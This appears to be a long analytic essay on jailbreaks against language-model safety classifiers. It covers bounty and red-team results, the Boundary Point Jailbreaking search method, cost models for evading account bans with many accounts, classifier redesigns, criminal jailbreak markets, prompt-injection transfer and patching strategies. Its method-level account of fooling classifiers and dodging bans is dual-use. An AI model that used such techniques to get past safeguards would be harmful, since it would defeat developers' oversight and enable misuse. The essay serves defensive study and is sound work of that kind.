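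Anthropic first ran a two-month bounty programme in which 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, and probably at least 3,200. An answer counted if it had at least half as much of the key information as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. By a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant got answers to six questions across all reports combined.

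This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic couldn't have deployed it. The participants, who earned money based on the scoring, also found it easier to exploit the scoring than to beat the classifiers. Many of the best reports reworded a question until it was nearly harmless or drew out a very long answer that scored points through its length.

The second trial was a public demonstration in February 2025 with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. On the third day, Anthropic announced prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks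 universal. Another was borderline because its inventor had to give the model parts of one answer.

These attackers averaged about 11 hours and 885 chats each, while the typical Crucible user stopped after 18 attempts. The count seems to leave out anyone who gave up before passing the first question, since exactly 339 people passed it. The attackers had advantages that a criminal would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic neither changed the classifiers during the week nor investigated people who kept setting them off.

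*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that human red-teamers later did better against a later system of the same design, finding four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 queries. The people who found them estimated that each took 27 hours on average. It had always been possible for people to beat the classifiers, but doing so took skill, days of work and a large group in which very few succeeded.

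### One bit per query

An outside attacker sees only whether a classifier like this blocks a request, not a score, gradient or explanation. GCG needs gradients, and PAIR's attacker model needs a refusal that contains some clue to what went wrong. A program that sees only the verdict can still vary a prompt and keep the versions that do better, but a strong classifier blocks nearly all of them, so the program can't tell a prompt that almost worked from one that was far off.

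Information theory puts a number on this. If a query has probability p of getting through, its verdict provides on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. When p is one half, this is a full bit. When p is one in a million, it is about 0.00002 bits, so 660,000 such queries provide only about 14 bits, the same as 14 yes-or-no questions with evenly balanced answers. People see the same verdicts, but they can also think about what the designers probably trained the classifier to catch, and try something else.

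Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, got around the problem by giving their program a series of easier tasks that led up to the real one. On a moderately difficult task, some versions of an attack pass and others fail, so the program can identify the better ones. The method, BPJ for short, also concentrates on borderline cases, where a slight improvement is most likely to change the classifier's decision. The team withheld the attacks it found, the code and some details of the method.

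Davies and colleagues explain the effect with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. When a program keeps only its best candidates, the average score rises in proportion to the covariance between a candidate's score and its chance of survival. If every candidate has the same score, the covariance is zero and selection doesn't raise the average.

They also tested the parts of the method separately on a simple classifier, a small OpenAI model instructed to block harmful requests. The full BPJ method succeeded after 25,000 to 30,000 queries. With the graded tasks but without the search for borderline cases, it took about five times as long. Random guessing in the style of Best-of-N never succeeded. The program therefore has to choose queries it can learn from, as well as make many of them.

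### What the attack achieved

BPJ produces a block of random-looking text that goes in front of a harmful question. In November 2025, Davies and colleagues used it against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the one that screens messages to GPT-5. They then tried the finished attacks on questions about biological misuse that the search hadn't used. They scored each reply based on how many of the specific technical details in that question's rubric it contained.

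| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to develop the attack | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of those queries | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best of 50 attempts at each question | 39.9% | 94.3% |
| Average with simple follow-up prompting | 68% | not given |
| Best score with follow-up prompting | 80.4% | not given |

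A score of 25.5% means that the replies contained, on average, about a quarter of the content listed in the rubrics, not that a quarter of the attempts succeeded. The averages leave out attempts that produced no reply, and would be lower if these were included. The two columns come from different sets of questions, so they don't show which company's classifier was better. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met the standard for a universal jailbreak in its bounty programme.

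The $330 covers only the queries. Developing BPJ took months, and even one month of a specialist's pay would be many times that sum. According to AISI's own summary, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the method with its inventors' help. Anthropic designed its classifiers mainly to stop less skilled attackers, who would struggle to do this. But a team that has built such a program can reuse it, as AISI did against two companies in the same month.

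BPJ automated only the attack on the classifiers. To overcome the model's own refusals, the team used a simple jailbreak that people had found. But the classifiers, which BPJ beat without human help, provided most of the protection. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty programme, 16% worked on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding a classifier for users' messages reduced this to 2%, and adding one for replies as well reduced it to 0.5%.

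BPJ also used its queries less efficiently than people did. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers found four universal jailbreaks with 695,000 queries, and BPJ needed about as many to find one. The systems weren't identical, so the comparison is rough. BPJ's advantage is that one operator can send all those queries without needing any new ideas about how to fool the classifier.

A more serious limitation is that the program ran on accounts exempt from bans. It set off the classifiers constantly, and an ordinary customer who did that would probably have lost access long before the search ended.

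### How many accounts a search would need

Suppose that a classifier flags a fraction f of an attacker's queries, and the company closes an account after B flags. A search of Q queries then uses up

$$\text{accounts} = \frac{Q f}{B}$$

If half the queries draw a flag and accounts close after 50 flags, an attacker would need 6,600 accounts to send the 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers and 8,000 to send the 800,000 against OpenAI's. The flag rate and the 50-flag limit are invented, but one half is a natural guess for the rate because a search gains the most information when about half its queries get through. If each new account cost $5, the 6,600 accounts would cost $33,000, a hundred times the cost of the queries.

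A skilled person would need far fewer accounts. In the public demonstration, people had about 81 chats an hour. At that rate, 27 hours of work is about 2,200 queries, which would use up 22 accounts under the same rule. A determined person could manage that, though it would be a nuisance. BPJ relies on a large volume of queries instead of human ingenuity, and a company can detect that volume if it looks at many queries together.

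The same rule would hardly affect most honest users. Someone with 0.05% of their queries wrongly flagged would reach 50 flags after about 100,000 queries, compared with 100 queries for the attacker. The rule would affect people whose work resembles what the classifier is trained to flag. For example, a biologist with 2% of queries flagged would lose the account after 2,500 queries.

Counting flags on each account isn't enough, because an attacker with 6,600 accounts could send just 100 queries from each. The company also has to notice that the accounts belong together, perhaps because they all send variations on the same text. Davies and colleagues recommend this kind of "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for patterns across a service's traffic. They doubt that a classifier judging one conversation at a time can fully prevent attacks like theirs.

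Monitoring also has to be quick, because the finished attack sets off far fewer alarms than the search for it, no matter who uses it. AISI dates its attack on GPT-5's classifier to 6 and 7 November 2025. If the whole search happened on those two days, it averaged more than four queries a second, and a weekly review of suspicious accounts would have come too late.

### The next generation of classifiers

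Cunningham and colleagues described Anthropic's replacement system in January 2026. They had found two weaknesses in the old one, both caused by judging messages and replies separately. Some attackers split a request into harmless-looking pieces and had the model put them together. Others had the model disguise its answer, for example by calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the reply seemed innocent to a classifier that hadn't seen the question. These attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, one attack lowered Claude Opus 4's score from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%.

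The team's first fix was an "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. This worked better but required 50% more computation. The team then added a smaller classifier to screen traffic first, so the larger one checked only about a tenth of it. In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that the guarded model produces anyway. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the reply.

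Red-teamers attacked each version in turn. In the table, "serious flaw" means an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries by red-teamers | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150 |
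| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust they have evaluated. It has the lowest rate of serious flaws, but the counts are too small to be sure the difference is real. At the old system's rates, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 serious flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none and about a one-in-three chance of no universal jailbreak. It is far more certain that the final system needs much less computation.

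The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside it did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that exists. Red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final system, but their 198,000 queries were fewer than a third of the number BPJ used on that system's predecessor.

The new system wrongly blocks few people. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have refused 0.05% of queries. Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the improvement is much smaller against the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their version of the old system. Both intermediate versions refused slightly fewer queries than the final one.

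That trial began on 1 December 2025, four days after the date AISI gives for the classifiers it attacked, so BPJ probably beat an earlier version. Anthropic has since reproduced the attack, and Davies and colleagues report its early findings. Probes may be harder for BPJ to beat than classifiers that read text, and training a classifier on attacks that BPJ has found may help it recognise new ones. Choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each query may also help, even if BPJ can beat either one alone. The attacker then doesn't know which classifier the next attempt will meet, and a change in the verdict may come from a switch of classifier rather than the change in the prompt. These findings are preliminary and come without success rates. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have built defences specifically against BPJ.

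### How long safeguards last in 2026

AISI also has experts who attack safeguards directly, and the time they take to succeed is one of the few measures that covers several companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on tests that began in November 2023. According to the technology news site UKTN (2025), the report found that the time needed to discover a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system tested still had some weakness.

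Several hours is much less than the 27 hours that successful bounty hunters needed, but AISI's experts can have unusual access. OpenAI says in a 2025 account of their work on its biological safeguards that it gave them prototypes, internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections and enforcement. An outsider would probably need longer. In 2026 the experts also found a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of a newer model, GPT-5.5, that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

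OpenAI has since strengthened several layers of its safeguards at once. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read the model's activations and improved its coverage of universal jailbreaks found by its own automated attacks. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, though these results cover only a fixed set of tests.

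Two other changes are more relevant to BPJ. OpenAI's safeguards now take more account of activity across conversations, and OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse more readily when a user seems high-risk. If a search is repeatedly flagged, Astra could therefore start refusing more readily before the search finishes, even if OpenAI hasn't yet closed the account.

In 2026 Anthropic described the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as one of several safeguards, alongside access controls, safety training and monitoring after the fact. According to the model's system card, when the classifiers detect a forbidden use, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to let fewer dangerous requests through, even though this meant blocking many harmless ones.

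Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether such a safeguard has failed. In June 2026 Anthropic disputed a public claim that someone had jailbroken Fable 5, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*. The company has since proposed a severity scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they didn't have, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use or is easy to discover. One that takes months of specialist work to discover gets no points for discoverability, so BPJ would have got none when AISI first developed it. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which doesn't rule out less serious ones.

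By the second half of 2026, some companies' safeguards had become much stronger than others'. FAR.AI, a research organisation, measured how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its July 2026 announcement, reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. An attacker content to use any of the four has little reason to work for months on a program like BPJ or to open thousands of accounts.

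## When one attacker's discovery is shared

Boundary Point Jailbreaking took months to develop, but each attack it produces is just a block of text. AISI withheld those texts because anyone who had one could have used it without repeating the search. Most jailbreaks are likewise much easier to copy than to discover.

Suppose 1,000 attackers each have a 1% chance of finding a working attack. If they work alone, about ten succeed. The chance that at least one succeeds is

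$$1-(1-0.01)^{1000} \approx 99.996\%$$

and if that one publishes the attack, all 1,000 can use it. Doubling every attacker's chance to 2% would raise the number who succeed from 10 to 20. Publication raises it to 1,000.

Sharing can also make up for bad choices in the quantal model. If three attacks are worth 3, 2 and 1, someone who picks at random gets 2 on average. If ten people pick at random, compare results and all switch to the best attack they found, they average 2.98. A lone attacker would need a λ of about 4 to do as well. Nobody in the group has to choose well, as long as the group has a judge good enough to recognise the best attack.

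Individual skill matters more when successes are rare:

| Each attacker's chance | Average number of finders among 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.025% | 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 10% |

Developers can move down this table by making attacks harder to find. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. If 40 times the work means one-fortieth as many people succeed, each attacker's chance falls from 1% to 0.025%, and a crowd of 1,000 will probably find nothing, though a crowd of 40,000 would again have about ten successes.

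The table assumes that attackers try different things. If they repeat the same familiar tricks, 1,000 people may cover no more kinds of attack than 50 independent attackers would. With a 1% chance for each of those 50, the chance of a discovery drops to about 40%. A thousand copies of a program that always makes the same choices are no better than one copy. Errors that waste an individual's attempts can help a group by spreading the group's attempts over more kinds of attack.

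### Patching time and the cost of each use

Publication also tells the developer about the attack. Suppose N attackers each have a chance p of finding the same attack, and the finders keep it secret. The developer takes D days to notice, so the finders have pND attacker-days of use between them. If one finder publishes at once, everyone can use the attack until the developer patches it T days later, which makes NT attacker-days. Publication therefore increases total use only if

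$$T > pD$$

With p at 1% and D at 90 days, the developer has about 22 hours to patch a published attack before publication makes things worse. If the ten finders have ten different attacks and the patch stops only the published one, the other nine keep theirs, and the developer has about two hours. (This counts attackers rather than harm. Ten skilled criminals with a secret attack could easily do more damage than 1,000 curious people with a public one.)

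Each use also has a cost, especially if the service bans accounts. If the service flags a fraction f of attempts and closes accounts after B flags, as in the earlier calculation, an account lasts B/f attempts. With a price of k for a new account and a chance q that an attempt succeeds, the account cost of each success is

$$\frac{kf}{Bq}$$

Suppose an account costs $4, and the service flags half of all attempts while a fifth succeed. If the service closes an account after 50 flags, each success costs 20 cents. If it closes an account after one flag, each success costs $10, and people who value the result at less than that will stop. But if the service flags only 1% of an attack's attempts, each success costs 20 cents again, even under the stricter rule. People who copy a finished attack that is rarely flagged therefore avoid most of the bans.

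An attacker who finds a jailbreak may keep it secret or sell it instead of publishing it. If each finder has a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one of the 1,000 attackers publishes is 63%. If each finder has a 1% chance, it is under 10%. The chance of publication therefore depends heavily on attackers' motives for sharing.

### From free tutorials to commercial tools

People were already sharing jailbreaks widely in 2023. *Do Anything Now* (2023) sorted jailbreak prompts from the internet into 131 clusters by similarity, which it calls communities. About 91% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. The larger clusters had spread more widely. They included variations on "DAN", which told ChatGPT to play a character that could "do anything now". Most discoveries seem to have had few imitators, but the count doesn't show how many people used each prompt, because copying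 a prompt unchanged doesn't make its cluster larger.

Some attackers share jailbreaks to build a reputation. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim, who joined a cybercrime forum in March 2026 and posted a free guide with six named techniques for jailbreaking Claude Opus. Trim told readers he was new and wanted to earn their trust. Another user confirmed in a detailed reply that the methods worked. In the guide, Trim also told readers which other models to use when Claude refused and where to buy a Claude API key for $4, which makes it cheap to recover from a ban.

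On 21 June, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a tool that scans websites for weaknesses and writes a report in under ten minutes. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help make money from it. The tool uses a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 to investigate serious weaknesses and another model, GLM-5, to write reports. (Maor dates the original guide to 13 March. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, gives 31 March, which fits better with Maor's statement that the tool followed "nearly three months later".)

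Customers of such a tool can use a jailbreak without seeing it. The seller can keep the prompt off public forums, which may delay a patch. But the seller has to send many customers' requests through a limited number of accounts, and a developer that watches for patterns across accounts might notice those requests.

Maor's evidence is mainly Trim's own posts, so it is more reliable on how quickly one criminal went from teaching to selling than on how well the tool works. The tool also includes 14 conventional scanning programs that could find many weaknesses without Claude.

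Maor is particularly concerned that Trim adapted the tool's instructions from a leaked system prompt, the hidden text that tells a model how to behave, for Claude Fable 5. He argues that an attacker who knows the exact rules no longer has to find them by trial and error. Anthropic doesn't consider revealing these prompts a cybersecurity risk and publishes them itself. Its classifiers are separate models, so an attacker can't learn what they will block from the system prompt.

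Offers of jailbreaks also appear soon after a model's release. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found a forum user who claimed to have extracted and bypassed Fable 5's system prompt one day after the model came out, as well as offers of Opus 4.8 jailbreaks on Telegram. These offers show demand, but sellers have an incentive to exaggerate.

Not every public claim gives others something they can use. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker, made the claim about Fable 5 that Anthropic disputed in June 2026. He posted screenshots and what he said was the system prompt. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the posts showed someone coaxing the model to continue after it had refused, not a bypass of the safeguards against the most dangerous uses. Even if he did bypass them, screenshots of the model's replies wouldn't let other people repeat the attack.

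### Attacks that work on other models

A shared attack reaches more targets if it also works on models other than the one its inventor used. Two large competitions measured this for prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers a month-long contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. About 62,000 succeeded. The organisers selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them on 19 models, some of which hadn't been in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the 44 scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all of them. Someone with access to the collection could therefore succeed often without any skill at writing attacks.

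Some attacks needed hardly any changes. One template worked on 58% of the scenarios for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% for Llama 3.3 70B once the attacker inserted the harmful task.

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their 2026 competition on all 13 original models and two others. Attacks that had beaten a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare.

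| Model the attack had beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% when rerun | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Dziemian and colleagues think attacks that work on resistant models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. They may be right, but only 44 attacks in the set had succeeded against Opus, and they came from a minority of the scenarios. If those scenarios were easy to attack on every model, that alone would make the attacks seem to transfer well. Participants could also adapt an attack from one model to another during the contest, which would make transfer look more common.

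In that competition, one participant's template accounted for 63 successful attacks across 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. The discovery of templates like this coincided with sudden increases in successful attacks on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1.

These results suggest that an attacker who can practise only on a weak model will find little that works on the strongest ones. But CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, a podcast interview from September 2026, describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The podcast's summary gives no success rates. In *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a program developed conversations that jailbroke a single open model, and the team then sent 40 of them unchanged to closed models. OpenAI's and Google's models flatly refused between none and four of the 40, while Claude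 Opus refused 26 and Claude Sonnet 25. A reply that isn't a flat refusal may still contain little of use, so counting all such replies as successful jailbreaks could overstate the success rate. The results still show that practising on an open model can help much more against some frontier models than others.

Readable conversations like these also seem to transfer better than strings of gibberish. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview with Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, reports that gradient-based attacks transfer less well than they once did because companies train their models in increasingly different ways. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) finds a more extreme version of this pattern, in which attacks on the text transfer between models but attacks on a model's internal representations don't. Models may respond similarly to the same sentence even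 if they represent it differently inside.

The same paper said that no method could produce universal jailbreaks for large frontier models without access to their internals, so attackers had to rely on transfer. Boundary Point Jailbreaking has since provided such a method, but transfer still lets an attacker avoid sending hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries to the target.

### Patches and private reports

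Anthropic had to patch Fable 5 within weeks of its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. (0DIN, which tests models against a catalogue of known attacks, blames Pliny's posts for the suspension, but Anthropic says that the order followed the Amazon report.)

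By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic restored access the next day. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration code. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier blocks variations.

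A developer can try to broaden a patch by having a language model write many variations on a reported attack and training a classifier on them. This may stop people who copy or slightly alter the original. It is less likely to work when someone shares a program for finding attacks, since people can run the program again after the patch. Published methods also help automated searches. In *Claudini*, for example, the agents built new attacks mostly from parts of old ones.

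Private reporting gives the developer time to patch before most attackers know about the attack. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit cybersecurity jailbreaks for Fable 5. It also plans to monitor important reporting channels around the clock and to begin temporary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. These measures shorten T. Rewards for private reports may also lower the chance that a finder publishes or sells an attack, though Trim's case suggests finders weigh reputation as well as money.

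Other people may already have an attack that its discoverer keeps secret. If one of the 1,000 attackers in the first example reports a discovery, about ten of the others have probably found a working attack too. Anthropic's proposed severity scale gives full marks for discoverability to a technique that is public or very easy to find, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. An attack that is confidential but fairly easy to find could therefore score too low. Under the scale, Anthropic can correct this by raising the final severity level, though it can't lower it.

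### Changing the safeguard at random

A developer can also make a shared attack less reliable by running several versions of a safeguard and choosing one at random for each message. Suppose there are two versions and three possible attacks:

| Attack | Success against version 1 | Success against version 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to version 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Fitted to version 2 | 10% | 90% | 50% |
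| Fitted to both | 60% | 60% | 60% |

An attacker who knows which version is running succeeds 90% of the time. With random switching, an attack fitted to one version succeeds only half the time. A search that scores each candidate on both versions would find the third attack and get 60%. In general, if sᵢ(x) is the chance that attack x gets past version i, and there are K versions,

$$\max_x \frac{1}{K}\sum_i s_i(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \max_x s_i(x)$$

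The left side is the success rate of the best single attack against random switching. The right side is the average success rate for an attacker who always knows the version and uses the best attack for it. The gap is the benefit of keeping the choice hidden. If one attack is the best against every version, the gap is zero and switching achieves nothing. Switching can do harm if one version is much stronger than the others, because the developer would do better to always use that version.

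Airport patrols rely on the same principle, but an attacker at an airport probably gets only one try. A jailbreaker who fails can resend the message, which may then go to the other version. If an attack works half the time and each try is independent, it will succeed at least once in five tries about 97% of the time. Random switching is therefore much more useful if failed attempts lead to bans. The developer could also require both versions to approve each message. If their errors were independent, the attack fitted to version 1 would succeed 9% of the time and the one fitted to both would succeed 36% of the time. Requiring both approvals would also block more harmless messages.

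Anthropic's preliminary work on Boundary Point Jailbreaking suggests that switching also makes the search harder. An attacker can average over repeated tries, but needs about 200 tries of each prompt to tell a 60% success rate from a 50% one with reasonable confidence, and the extra tries will draw more flags.

Differences between existing models give a rough idea of how much variety could help. Differences in training can protect well against gibberish, since GCG's injections almost never transferred to GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. These differences helped much less against the human attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. In the 2025 competition, models from the same company also tended to share weaknesses, so a developer who makes two versions of a safeguard from similar data may get little variety. Variety helps less against a search that averages over several models, as Zou and colleagues'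 did.

### Which defenders see the attacks

Sharing an attack publicly can also help developers, who can then train on it. 0DIN replayed its catalogue on successive Claude models and found 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The last count is a minimum because the June suspension interrupted the tests. The decline from 130 to 91 is more reliable. It suggests that attacks lose value as they age, though general safety improvements could have caused it without training on those particular attacks. These results, like the failure of all the human attacks on GPT-5.6, come from testing known attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well a model resists new ones.

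A company can replace a model that is vulnerable to an attack, even without training on that attack. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A company can't replace an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, because they can keep using the old version. Davies found that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones even before an attack became public.

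Competition organisers can share attacks with defenders without making them public. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model. They gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full collection to government institutes in Britain and the United States. Anthropic therefore received the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, but the other companies didn't receive them from the organisers, even though those attacks succeeded in 44% to 81% of attempts against other models. Sharing attacks more widely among companies would let them patch weaknesses they may not know about, but more people could then leak the attacks.
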